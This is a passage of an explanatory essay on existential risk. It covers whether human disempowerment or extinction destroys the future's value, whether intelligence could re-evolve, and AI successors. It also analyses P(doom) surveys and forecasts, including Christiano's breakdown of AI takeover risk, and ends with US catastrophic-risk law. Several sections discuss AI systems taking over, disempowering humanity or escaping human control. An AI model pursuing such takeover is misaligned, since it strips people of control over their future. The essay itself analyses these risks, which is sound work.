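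0.1 × 80 + 0.9 × 1 = 8.9

If extinction is worth 0, disempowerment would lose about 85 per cent as much value as extinction, which meets Greaves's lower threshold for an existential disaster but not her higher one. If the AIs had an even chance of creating something worth 80, the expected value would be 40.5, and the loss would be about a third of the loss from extinction. Disempowerment would then meet neither threshold, although people would have lost just as much power.

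Kulveit and colleagues would at least partly reject the second conclusion. They call relative disempowerment an enormous loss of human potential because humanity could no longer direct resources towards ends of its own choosing, even if the quality of life never fell below today's. *Levels of Doom* similarly holds that in a good future, anyone who wanted to become more than human should have the resources and freedom to do so, with no ceiling on how much they could matter. A world in which AIs let people grow only into "ornamental" roles would not meet this standard, however pleasant it was.

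The loss would also fall unevenly. A president or the head of a large company would give up real power, and the citizens of a democracy would give up a small share in choosing their government. A farmer in a dictatorship, who has never had a vote and can't afford a doctor, would give up almost nothing he has now and would gain a great deal. But he would lose the chance that his grandchildren will one day govern themselves.

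## Whether the end of humans would end everything of value

If humans died out, other beings could still make the future go well. For human extinction not to be an existential disaster, these beings would have to survive us or appear later, be capable of lives worth living, and create most of the value that humanity would have created. They might be another species on Earth, AI systems, altered humans, or a civilisation from another planet. People who value humanity for its own sake would regret its loss however well these other beings did.

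### What it would take to sterilise Earth

Life as a whole is very hard to destroy. Sloan, Alves Batista and Loeb (2017), in *The Resilience of Life to Astrophysical Events*, asked what event in space could kill even tardigrades, tiny animals that can survive decades of freezing and a few minutes at 150 degrees Celsius. Life around volcanic vents on the ocean floor needs no sunlight, and a burst of radiation strong enough to kill tardigrades in deep water would boil the sea first. Sloan and colleagues therefore looked for events that could boil the oceans.

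The oceans contain about 1.35 × 10²¹ kilograms of water, and warming a kilogram by one degree takes 4,184 joules. Warming all of it by 100 degrees takes

1.35 × 10²¹ × 4,184 × 100 ≈ 5.6 × 10²⁶ joules

| Event | What would boil the oceans | How likely that is |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroid impact | A mass of at least 1.7 × 10¹⁸ kg | Only 19 known asteroids and a few dwarf planets are heavy enough |
| Supernova (exploding star) | One within 0.13 light years | The nearest star is 4.2 light years away, and the nearest that might explode is about 150 |
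| Gamma-ray burst (a beam of radiation from a distant explosion) | One within 45 light years, aimed at Earth | About 3 in 10 billion per billion years |

The asteroid would have to be roughly a thousand times as heavy as the one that ended the age of the dinosaurs. This is a minimum, because the calculation assumes that all the energy of the impact heats the water. Sloan and colleagues put the rate of such impacts at no more than about one in 100,000 per billion years. Their figure for sterilisation from all causes is less than one in ten million per billion years. This is lower than their limit for asteroids alone, so the asteroid limit is safer to use. An event with about a hundredth of the energy might evaporate part of the ocean and set off a runaway greenhouse effect, but they think this would still be very rare.

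Even if tardigrades survived, a planet of them would be a poor substitute for human civilisation. Greaves thinks humans are special because they have an unusually high capacity for well-being and are the only species on Earth with any realistic chance of settling space. The value of the long-term future without humans would depend on whether another species came to share those qualities.

Complex life is easier to kill than tardigrades, but it can recover. *Gamma Ray Bursts Effects on Extinction and Survivability in the Galaxy* (Sade, Tsarfati and Birnholtz, 2026) describes the effects of a burst too weak to boil the oceans. The radiation strikes only one side of the planet, usually for a minute or less, but it creates nitrogen compounds that destroy ozone around the world. More of the Sun's ultraviolet light then reaches the ground for up to a decade. A burst strong enough to remove over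 90 per cent of the ozone has about an even chance of striking Earth in any 500-million-year period.

Animals that live on land and are active by day would suffer a mass extinction. Those that live in water, burrow or come out at night would have some shelter, as our ancestors did for most of the past 540 million years. Sade and colleagues estimate that evolution would need around 100 million years to make up for the loss. They assume that life would then evolve along a path parallel to the one that led to us, which other researchers dispute.

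### Whether intelligence would evolve again

In 1983, the physicist Brandon Carter argued that the evolution of beings like us was a very lucky accident. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025), in *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life*, set out his reasoning before criticising it. Humans appeared about halfway through the Sun's life of ten billion years. Carter assumed that the pace of evolution is unrelated to how long a star burns, so it is odd that the two times are so close. If intelligence usually evolved in much less time than a star lasts, we should expect to find ourselves on a much younger Earth. If it usually takes far longer than a star lasts, it never appears on most planets and tends to appear late on the few where it does, and we must be on one of those few.

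On Carter's account, evolution had to get through one or more "hard steps". *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007) defines these as essential steps that are against the odds within the time allowed. Candidates include the origin of life, photosynthesis that produces oxygen, complex cells, animals and human intelligence. If a planet stays habitable for a time *t* and intelligence requires *n* hard steps, then on the lucky planets the last step happens, on average, at

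*t* × *n* / (*n* + 1)

Carter took *t* to be ten billion years. Humans arrived after about 4.5 billion, which fits a single hard step. But Earth will probably stop supporting complex life long before the Sun burns out. Mills and colleagues report estimates that land plants, at least, will run out of carbon dioxide or overheat in 1.0 to 1.9 billion years. On those estimates, humans arrived about four-fifths of the way through the habitable period, which fits four hard steps.

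In *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, Watson (2025) adjusts the formula because a step can take a long time to change the planet. Oxygen, for example, did not build up in the air until about half a billion years after photosynthesis began to produce it. Allowing 1.5 billion years for such delays reduces the best fit to two or three steps, including the emergence of humans.

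In *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021) used a statistical model and the dates of the major evolutionary transitions to estimate how long such transitions usually take. They found that the expected times probably exceed Earth's lifetime, perhaps by many orders of magnitude.

That would make intelligence rare in the universe, but if a plague wiped out humans and nothing else, evolution would have to repeat only the last step, because complex cells, animals and large brains would still exist. If a new technological species takes *w* years on average to appear, and is equally likely to appear at any moment, the chance that one appears in the next billion years is 1 − e^(−1 billion/*w*).

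| Average wait for a new technological species | Chance within a billion years |
|---|---|
| 100 million years | Over 99.9% |
| 1 billion years | 63% |
| 10 billion years | 10% |
| 100 billion years | 1% |

If the disaster also killed all the animals, and their evolution was a hard step too, both steps would have to happen again. With an average wait of ten billion years for each, the chance falls to about 0.5 per cent.

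The row that applies depends on how hard the last step is. Watson considers it unlikely, because he sees no fundamental reason why a technological species could not have arisen at any time in the past 500 million years. Mills and colleagues doubt that there were any hard steps. They argue that each innovation had to wait until conditions on Earth allowed it. People need at least half of today's oxygen level to live anywhere permanently, and the air has reliably held that much for only about 400 million years. Most of the long wait for humans can therefore be explained without a lucky accident.

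Mills and colleagues also question how unusual human intelligence is. Crows use tools, and so do octopuses, whose last common ancestor with us was probably a tiny marine worm. Humans may be the only technological species today because they took over the niche and drove their rivals, possibly including the Neanderthals, to extinction. If an industrial civilisation had existed hundreds of millions of years ago, it would arguably have left no traces we could recognise. Mills and colleagues claim only to have offered a testable alternative to the hard-steps model, not to have refuted it.

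Popular Science's *New theory ups the odds that intelligent aliens exist* reports that, under the theory, some other intelligent life could "readily emerge" if humans went extinct. Human extinction would remove an obstacle if humans have been keeping rivals out. But the air was breathable for nearly 400 million years before humans existed, and as far as anybody knows no animal built a civilisation in that time, which competition from humans cannot explain. We also can't infer much about how easily intelligence evolves from the fact that it evolved once, since we could not have observed anything else. The evidence is compatible with almost any row of the table.

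A new technological species might also waste its chance. If humans had just killed themselves with their own inventions, that would be some evidence that such species tend to. Its values might be worse than ours as well. Descendants of a social animal that cares for its young might come to value kindness towards strangers, but descendants of a solitary hunter might not. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that another technological species evolves, a 50 per cent chance that it then avoids destroying itself, and that its future would be worth 80 per cent as much as ours. The expected value after human extinction is then

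0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.2

or a fifth of what it would have been. Human extinction would still destroy four-fifths of the future's value, which is an existential disaster if the threshold is half but not if it is nine-tenths.

### AI systems and altered humans as successors

Engineers might create successors to humans within decades. Greaves thinks replacement by genetically enhanced descendants or AI need not be a catastrophe, because what matters from an impartial point of view is that large numbers of beings have good lives throughout the long future. Bostrom defines humanity broadly for a similar reason. In a passage quoted in *Existential risks are not just about humanity*, he doubts that the "biological species concept tracks what we have reason to value".

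Some researchers welcome machine successors. The roboticist Hans Moravec called them our "mind children" in the title of a 1988 book. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training AI by trial and error), argued in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that succession to digital intelligence or augmented humans is inevitable. He gave four reasons: no single authority speaks for humanity, researchers will figure out how intelligence works, they won't stop at the human level, and the most intelligent beings will eventually gain resources and power. He thought we could choose to regard these beings as our offspring and take pride in them.

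Sutton's four reasons are about what will happen and don't show that it would be good, so a person could accept them all and still conclude that we are heading for a disaster. The case for welcoming successors depends on comparing them to children. Parents don't usually think it a tragedy that their children will outlive them, have different tastes and run the world in their own way. If machines could think, love and discover things, it might be prejudice to mind that they were made of silicon.

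But parents have good reason to believe that their children can feel, because babies have the same kind of nervous system as adults and react to pain in the same way. A language model learns from a vast amount of human writing, so it could describe grief convincingly whether or not it felt any. What it says about its feelings is therefore poor evidence of whether it has any, and there is no agreed test for this. The objection is weaker against altered humans, who would still have living brains, although a large enough change to those brains could raise the same doubt.

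Sentience would not be enough either, because a sentient AI might fill the galaxy with factories that did little good for anybody, including itself. Human children inherit much of their moral outlook from evolution and learn more of it from people who love them, while developers still cannot reliably choose an AI's goals. A defender of succession can reply that humans also have a terrible record and that better successors are possible. That is a reason to try to build better successors, but not to expect them from whichever company builds the most powerful system first.

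Even if the successors were excellent, the way they replaced humanity could be appalling. Children inherit the world when their parents die, but they are not entitled to kill their parents for it. A majority vote to replace humanity would not remove this objection, because the majority would still have no right to kill people who had voted no. The objection is only to imposing succession, so it would disappear if people lived out their lives beside the machines and freely chose to have few or no children.

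Even somebody who would welcome the right successors to humanity has a strong reason to wait. A thousand years spent finding out whether machines can feel would be a tiny part of a long future. The main danger of waiting is that humanity might destroy itself in the meantime. But even a 10 per cent risk of that would be much less bad than giving the future to machines that have only a 50 per cent chance of being able to enjoy it.

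### Civilisations elsewhere

Greaves holds that the happiness of aliens in a distant galaxy would not make up for human extinction, because the aliens would have been just as happy if we had survived. Similarly, the existence of millions of other houses does not make up for a family's loss of their own.

In one example in *Disambiguating Doom*, "Klingon colonists" arrive after human extinction and build something even better. This is compatible with Greaves's view, although it seems to contradict it. Greaves excludes only value that doesn't depend on whether humanity continues, and the colonists could not have built what they did if humans had survived. If they used the stars we would have used, their achievements would partly make up for the loss of ours.

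Only the value that the colonists add should offset the loss. Suppose humanity would have created a future worth 100 with those stars, and the colonists create one worth 80. If they would otherwise have stayed at home, the loss from extinction is 20. If they would otherwise have settled equally good stars nearby and created the same 80 there, the loss is the full 100. Human extinction would therefore be less of a loss in a crowded universe, where civilisations compete for space, than in one with plenty of room.

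We have little evidence that such colonists exist. Even slow spacecraft could cross the Milky Way in about 100 million years, roughly a hundredth of the galaxy's age, so a civilisation that wanted to settle it has probably had time to reach us. Watson considers the hard-steps model the simplest explanation of why we see nobody. Mills and colleagues reply that most people who search for alien signals do not find the lack of signals puzzling, because they have searched so little of the sky.

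The hopes for a new species on Earth and for alien colonists are linked, because if human-like intelligence is a very hard step, it is unlikely to evolve again here and has probably seldom evolved elsewhere. Telescopes may provide some evidence. Watson expects planets with oxygen-rich air to be extremely rare, and he regards oxygen together with methane as a strong sign of thriving life. Finding both gases on a planet would count against his view of photosynthesis, but it would not show how often animals build civilisations.

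### Hazards that end more than humanity

Two disasters that both kill every human can leave very different prospects behind them.

| Hazard | Who might still create a valuable future |
|---|---|
| A plague that infects only humans | Descendants of today's animals, or aliens |
| A disaster that kills most animals and plants | Species that evolve much later, if there is time, or aliens |
| An impact that boils the oceans | Aliens |
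| A hostile AI that spreads through space | The AI itself, if it is sentient and has good values, or aliens it never reaches |
| Vacuum decay | Only civilisations too far away for it to reach |

We cannot infer from Earth's 4.5 billion years of survival that vacuum decay, the drop of empty space to a lower energy state, is rare. Nobody could observe that it had already destroyed them, so we would see a long history of survival however common it was.

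In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (2005), Max Tegmark and Bostrom got round this problem by using the date when Earth formed. Suppose that disasters of this kind struck any given place once every 100 million years on average. A planet that formed a billion years later than another would have to survive ten more of these intervals before it could have observers, and its chance would be e⁻¹⁰, or about one in 22,000. Nearly all observers would then live on planets that formed very early. But Earth formed about nine billion years after the Big Bang, when many suitable planets were already old. They concluded, with 99.9 per cent confidence, that sterilising disasters from outside happen at most once in a billion years.

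This puts an upper limit of about one in ten million per century on the natural risk, and the true risk may be far lower. The limit covers killer strangelets and other cosmic disasters as well as vacuum decay, but not dangers that arise only with technology, such as nuclear war or engineered plagues. Particle colliders are partly an exception, because if their collisions could destroy planets, cosmic rays would have been doing so long before anyone built a collider.

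Harling (2020), in *X-risks to all life v. to humans*, argues that a hazard's effect on other species matters because it changes the chance that intelligent life will evolve again. This could reverse the ranking of two hazards. In an invented example, a plague has a 1 per cent chance of killing every human this century and would spare other species. Mirror bacteria, which might also overwhelm the immune systems of animals and plants, have a 0.6 per cent chance of killing every human and most other complex life. The human future is worth 100, and a future built by a new species would be worth 80.

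| | Plague | Mirror bacteria |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of human extinction | 1% | 0.6% |
| Expected loss if re-evolution is fairly easy (60% after the plague, 5% after the bacteria) | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| Expected loss if re-evolution is very hard (5% after the plague, almost 0% after the bacteria) | 0.96 | 0.60 |

Someone who cares only about human survival would rank the plague first, but someone who cares about the value of the future might rank the bacteria first, though only if intelligence evolves fairly easily. Even then, the possibility of a new species reduces the loss from the plague only by about half. To reduce it tenfold, there would have to be a 90 per cent chance that a new species would evolve and do just as well as humans. People's estimates of how likely a hazard is to kill everyone often differ by a factor of ten or more, so those estimates will usually affect the ranking more.

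The ranking can also change for people who think that wild animals' lives contain more suffering than enjoyment. *Questioning the value of extinction risk reduction* points out that, on this view, the end of all life on Earth could be good if the world would otherwise stay much as it is. Human extinction alone would be bad if only humans could ever end the animals' suffering. People who hold both beliefs would consider the plague that spares animals worse than the impact that boils the oceans.

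## What risk estimates measure

Published estimates of the chance that AI leads to doom range from below 0.01 per cent to 99.99 per cent. Much of this spread is real disagreement, but some of it arises because people were estimating the chances of different events. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), for example, lists eleven people's figures as estimates of extinction risk, including 20 per cent for Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and 46 per cent for the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. Neither figure was for extinction alone. The table shows the event and deadline for some well-known estimates.

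| Who | Figure | Event | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic (2026) | Over 10% | AI causes human extinction | Within a decade |
| Geoffrey Hinton, Nobel laureate (2026) | About 10% | AI kills all humans | Within a decade |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 10–25% | Something goes "really quite catastrophically wrong" for civilisation | None |
| Yoshua Bengio (2023) | 20% | AI "turns out catastrophic" | None |
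| Paul Christiano (2023) | 46% | Humanity irreversibly ruins its future | Ten years after powerful AI |

Hubinger's estimate appears in the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026), and Hinton's appears in International Business Times Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes Amodei and Bengio. Averaging the five figures would not give the probability of any particular outcome.

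Estimates also change as people repeat them. Hubinger wrote about the next decade, but the summary above the Los Angeles Times article has "this decade", which ends about six years sooner. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) gives Hinton's figure as 10 to 20 per cent. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) gives it as 50 per cent, from a Wikipedia list. It describes the list as covering human extinction, although the definition it quotes from Wikipedia covers all "existentially catastrophic outcomes".

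Researchers had this problem before "P(doom)" became a popular term. *Existential risk from AI survey results*, a post about a survey of 44 people, compares their answers with about fifteen earlier estimates. It notes that one of these covered only AI systems working against humans, and that another, by Christiano, focused on a single way alignment could fail.

### The AI Impacts surveys

The most quoted survey figures come from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley that surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 results, from 2,778 researchers who had published in leading journals or conferences. Each respondent received, at random, one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

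| Version in 2023 | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause this outcome | 5% | 16.2% |
| They cause it within the next 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI causes it | 10% | 19.4% |

The last question is narrower than the first because it leaves out cases where people control the AI that causes the outcome, such as a dictator using it to take over the world. A consistent person can't give the narrower question a higher probability, yet its median answer was twice as high. Different people answered the two questions, so each person may have been consistent. Mentioning a loss of control may have made the danger easier to imagine.

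AI Impacts collected the latest answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, AI Impacts invited researchers at 19,874 email addresses, received 2,052 replies and analysed 1,580 of them after removing people it had invited by mistake. On the general question, the median rose from 5 to 10 per cent and the mean from 16.2 to 18.3 per cent. Across all three versions, 51 per cent of 1,489 respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance and 26 per cent gave at least 25 per cent.

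The doubling of the median probably exaggerates the change in opinion, since the mean rose by only about an eighth. People tend to answer in round numbers such as 5 and 10, so a small shift in the middle of the group can double the median.

None of these figures estimates the chance of human extinction. Two people could both answer 10 per cent, one thinking of AI killing everyone and the other of AI leaving everyone alive but powerless. Even so, Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that when the 2023 results came out, the headlines were variations on a 5 per cent chance that AI "could wipe out humanity".

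The question doesn't quite measure existential disaster either. A collapse that left people in charge of their own affairs but permanently unable to rebuild industry could destroy most of the future's value without disempowering anyone. Respondents also had to decide whether a rich and comfortable world run by AI would be "similarly" severe, and Kulveit and colleagues would disagree with their critics about that.

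AI Impacts also asked respondents to suppose that AI could outperform humans at every task, and to give the chance that the long-run outcome would be "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* reports that 38 per cent of them gave at least 10 per cent in 2023. These estimates assume that such AI exists, so someone who thought it had an even chance of ever existing would have to halve their figure to get the overall risk from it. "Extremely bad" could also include a world full of suffering in which humans survived and kept some power.

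### Who answers the surveys

About 15 per cent of the researchers contacted took part in 2023, and about 10 per cent in 2024. If people worried about AI were more likely to reply, the results would be too high. The lead author, Katja Grace, gives several reasons to doubt this in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The invitation did not mention risk, and about 95 per cent of those who started the survey finished it. In 2023, respondents who had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5 per cent. This is good evidence that the median was not produced by people with a strong concern about AI, but it doesn't show how those who never replied would have answered.

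The survey may also miss some of the researchers closest to the most advanced systems. Its authors think people at the leading companies are probably underrepresented, Portfolio reports, because those companies now publish less in the places where AI Impacts finds its sample. Interviews by Palisade Research, a non-profit organisation, do not correct this, because Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and acknowledges that they are not representative. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech report, describes twelve of the interviews. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at about half, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10 per cent or more.

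People who choose to attend an event on AI risk can give a very different answer to nearly the same question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the median estimate at a public event at Harvard was about 50 per cent before the discussion. The organisers had also added a condition about "unimpeded" AI development to the question.

Language models agree with each other much more closely than researchers do. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 models from 33 developers the AI Impacts question. Their median estimate was 10 per cent, and the middle 90 per cent of their estimates lay between 3.5 and 15.8 per cent, while researchers' answers ran from 0 to 100 per cent. This agreement is weak evidence about the risk because the models' estimates are far from independent. The models learned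 from much of the same writing, which probably included earlier survey results.

### Asking about catastrophe and extinction separately

The Forecasting Research Institute asked about these outcomes separately in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The 169 participants were experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting nearer events. They discussed their forecasts and tried to persuade each other. The institute defined a catastrophe as the deaths of at least a tenth of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall to fewer than 5,000 people. These are the median forecasts for 2100.

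| Cause | Experts: catastrophe | Experts: extinction | Superforecasters: catastrophe | Superforecasters: extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12% | 3% | 2.1% | 0.38% |
| Nuclear war | 8% | 0.55% | 4% | 0.074% |
| Any cause | 20% | 6% | 9% | 1% |

The superforecasters thought nuclear war was about twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe, but that AI was about five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction. A single figure for "doom" would have hidden this reversal. Their estimates for nuclear war fit the evidence on famine, which suggests that a nuclear war could kill billions of people but would probably leave survivors.

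The tournament's definition of extinction is slightly broader than the ordinary one. Humanity would count as extinct even if 4,000 people survived, although Rodriguez puts the minimum viable population at 1,000 or fewer. Neither question covered a permanent dictatorship or any other disaster in which most people survived. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports the tournament's figure for extinction from AI as near 3 per cent, which was the experts' median. The superforecasters' median was about an eighth of that.

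The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel of AI experts, along with superforecasters and members of the public. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* presents their answers from May and June 2026. Respondents estimated the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe in which more than 10 per cent of the people alive at the start of a five-year period die by its end. The survey included a slow scenario, in which AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and a rapid one, in which it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

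| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

These are the experts' medians, and each assumes that its scenario comes true. To get an overall forecast, one has to weight them by the chance of each scenario. If there were only these two, and the rapid one had a 20 per cent chance, the risk by 2100 would be

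0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2% = 3.6%

The experts also gave a 15 per cent chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 if progress is rapid. The definition leaves unclear whether ordinary deaths count towards the 10 per cent. About 300 million people die in a typical five-year period, nearly 4 per cent of everyone alive. If those deaths count, a disaster that killed another 500 million or so would be enough; otherwise it would have to kill over 800 million.

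Other forecasts count much smaller events as catastrophes. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 AI risks each had a more than 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if nothing much changes. Their examples of a catastrophe were over a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses. Hurricane Katrina, which killed fewer than 2,000 people in 2005, would have met the financial threshold. The result is therefore compatible with the Institute's far lower figures.

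None of these forecasts measures the chance that humanity permanently loses control of its future. The Institute's panel came closest with a question about democracy. The median expert gives roughly a 25 per cent chance that, if AI progress is rapid, two of the eight democracies among the ten largest economies will have become authoritarian by 2040. That would be very bad, but it might not be permanent, since those governments could fall by 2060.

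### Christiano's separate estimates

In *My views on "doom"*, a 2023 LessWrong post, Paul Christiano answered several versions of the question because people kept misunderstanding his figures. *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model* reproduces the full breakdown.

| Event | Chance | How it breaks down |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 22% | 15% from AI that humans build, 7% from later AI that those systems build |
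| Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI | 20% | 11% through takeover, 9% in other ways, such as a more destructive war |
| Humanity irreversibly ruins its future within ten years of powerful AI | 46% | 22% takeover, 9% other mass death, 15% something else, such as a permanent dystopia |

By "powerful AI", he meant AI that makes human labour obsolete. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists his figure of 46 per cent under extinction risk, but in more than half of those cases most people are still alive ten years later. Of the 22 per cent for takeover, 11 points involve the deaths of most people. Adding the other 11 to the 15 per cent for other failures gives 26 per cent for a ruined future without mass death.

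Christiano had separated "dying" from "having a bad future", but a commenter still found "dying" ambiguous. It could mean that everyone dies or that only most people do. An AI might also leave so few survivors that humanity would die out once they had lived out their natural lives. Christiano replied that by "most" he meant more than half. He also admitted that the last row was somewhat imprecise, because he had called the 9 per cent "extinction" although he had defined it as most people dying.

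Another reader objected that a future need not be either good or irreversibly ruined. For example, an immortal dictator might rule for a thousand years before humanity got another chance. The long-run future might still be excellent, but nobody should rush towards it. Christiano's categories don't cover a disaster like this, which would last for many generations but not forever.

He said readers should treat his numbers as having "0.5 significant figures", and that he might give 33 per cent one day and 66 another. Those estimates are also more than three years old. In September 2026, he said he saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). This describes the event more exactly than most estimates do, but includes no percentage.

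### How one set of beliefs gives four answers

As in the formula from Sienicki and Sienicki, the chance of an existential disaster is the sum of two parts:

P(E) = P(E and a catastrophe) + P(E without a catastrophe)

This holds for any definition of catastrophe, as long as both parts use the same one. Christiano's figures, for example, are 20 per cent for a ruined future in which most people die soon and 26 per cent for one in which they don't.

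Suppose someone assigns a probability to each combination of gigadeath (G), premature extinction (X) and existential disaster (E) this century. The numbers are invented.

| What happens | Chance |
|---|---|
| None of the three | 75% |
| G alone | 8% |
| X alone | 1% |
| E alone | 7% |
| G and X | 0.5% |
| G and E | 3% |
| X and E | 0.5% |
| All three | 5% |

If a friend asks for her P(doom), her answer depends on what she takes "doom" to mean.

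| Meaning of "doom" | Calculation | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 5 | 7% |
| Existential disaster | 7 + 3 + 0.5 + 5 | 15.5% |
| Gigadeath | 8 + 0.5 + 3 + 5 | 16.5% |
| Any of the three | 100 − 75 | 25% |

Her four answers are consistent with each other. Adding the first three would give 39 per cent, which is far too high because it counts the overlapping cases two or three times.

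The 15.5 per cent risk of existential disaster consists of 8 per cent with a gigadeath and 7.5 per cent without one. We therefore can't use the Institute's forecasts of catastrophe as forecasts of existential disaster. To convert them, we would need to know what share of such catastrophes would be existential and how likely an existential disaster is without one.

Her answer to the AI Impacts question would be harder to predict. If AI were the cause in every case, she would count the 7 per cent for extinction, plus whatever part of the 10 per cent for existential disasters with survivors she judged to be disempowerment as severe as extinction. She could reasonably answer anything from 7 to 17 per cent.

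### Whether to drop "P(doom)"

Some people who discuss AI risk want to stop using "P(doom)" because two people can both expect doom before 2100 and still disagree on almost everything they should do about it. It is also unclear whether the number includes dangers unrelated to AI. One suggestion is to distinguish at least four outcomes instead, based on whether humans survive and whether the future is worth a great deal or very little.

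A more radical objection is that nobody should give these numbers at all. Hinton told CNN that anyone who estimates such a probability is "just making a wild guess", according to Axios, although he has made such guesses himself. Sienicki and Sienicki decline to estimate the chance of extinction. They instead examine each step by which AI might cause it, and point out that evidence for one step does not necessarily support the whole sequence. Splitting a guess into eight smaller ones could also make it look more scientific than it is.

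As AI Impacts points out in response to the complaint about guessing, a government deciding whether to rush or regulate a technology always relies on some guess about the harms and benefits, even if nobody writes it down. The survey results also disprove the claim that nobody who works in AI is worried. This holds even if the researchers are poor forecasters, because the claim is about what they think.

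A single number also has advantages. It is easy to remember, and it can show how one person's opinion changes from year to year if that person keeps using it to mean the same thing. It may also be enough for some decisions. Someone might refuse to help build a dangerous system because of a 25 per cent chance of at least one of the three events, without needing to know which was most likely.

But separate figures make disagreements easier to find. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, said on the podcast *Doom Debates* that his P(doom) was about 12 per cent and his chance of extinction by 2050 was at least 9 per cent. If his P(doom) includes that extinction risk, extinction accounts for at least three-quarters of it. In Christiano's estimate, outcomes in which most people die account for only 20 of the 46 percentage points, or 43 per cent, and some of those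 outcomes would leave survivors. The two men therefore disagree about what a disaster would look like as well as how likely one is, which their totals of 12 and 46 per cent would not show on their own.

The best compromise is to use "P(doom)" to start conversations, but not to average the figures or base policy on them. Separate estimates for two or three kinds of catastrophe are usually enough, and they need not be precise. Most people could say whether extinction accounts for most of their P(doom) or only a little of it, even if they could not justify choosing 7 per cent over 8.

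### What a usable estimate has to specify

Like a claim about gigadeath, a risk estimate should specify a cause and a period, so "a 10 per cent chance of doom" might become "a 10 per cent chance that AI causes human extinction before 2036". The period matters because a 10 per cent chance over the next ten years would grow to about 54 per cent by 2100 if the yearly risk stayed constant.

The speaker should also state any assumptions behind an estimate. In the discussion of his post, Christiano put the chance that AI built by humans would take over at about 50 per cent if nobody tried to prevent it, and 15 per cent given the efforts he expected. Greenblatt's 25 per cent is the chance of extinction if a takeover happens. Someone who gave takeover a 22 per cent chance and accepted Greenblatt's figure would put the chance of extinction through takeover at 5.5 per cent.

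Anyone estimating the risk of existential disaster also has to specify how much of the future's value must be lost and what makes a future valuable. In the example above, the 7 per cent for existential disaster alone might consist of 4 per cent for a cruel dictatorship and 3 per cent for a peaceful world that never develops advanced technology. Bostrom would count both. Someone who valued equality above technology might count only the dictatorship, which would lower the total from 15.5 to 12.5 per cent even if the two agreed about what will happen.

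Forecasts of mass deaths are easier to check than forecasts of extinction or permanent loss. After five years, a statistician could count the dead and decide whether a catastrophe had met the 10 per cent threshold. An extinction would leave nobody to record it, and people living under a dictatorship could not be sure that it would last for ever. A good record of predicting mass deaths is only indirect evidence that a forecaster can predict extinction or permanent loss.

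## How the distinction changes laws and priorities

Courts and regulators, like forecasters, can check deaths and damage far more easily than a loss of humanity's potential. Recent American state laws on AI therefore set their thresholds in deaths, injuries and money, with the death thresholds millions of times lower than a gigadeath. Only one of the four main laws compared here mentions extinction in its definitions, and none mentions lost potential.

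### What the laws count

The US Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which became law in December 2022, requires the Department of Homeland Security to report to Congress on such risks every ten years. Title 6 of the U.S. Code defines "existential risk" as "the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction". This definition is narrower than Bostrom's because it leaves out a permanent dictatorship or a collapse with survivors.

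The Act has a second category, "global catastrophic risk", for events "consequential enough to significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". The definition includes no figure for deaths or financial losses. An earlier bill, which ProPublica's *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022) summarises, also included "destroy" in this definition. Removing the word probably makes little difference, since anything that destroys civilisation also harms it. A permanent world dictatorship would arguably qualify too, but it would be in the same category as a war from which the world recovered in twenty years.

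RAND carried out the first assessment under the Act. In *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) argue that the death toll alone cannot determine whether an event is a catastrophe, because one that killed comparatively few people could still bring civil society to a halt. They also consider damage to ecosystems, disruption of economies and governments, and "reduced human capability". This last category, based on the work of the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, includes people's control over their own environment, so a surveillance state could reduce human capability without killing anybody.

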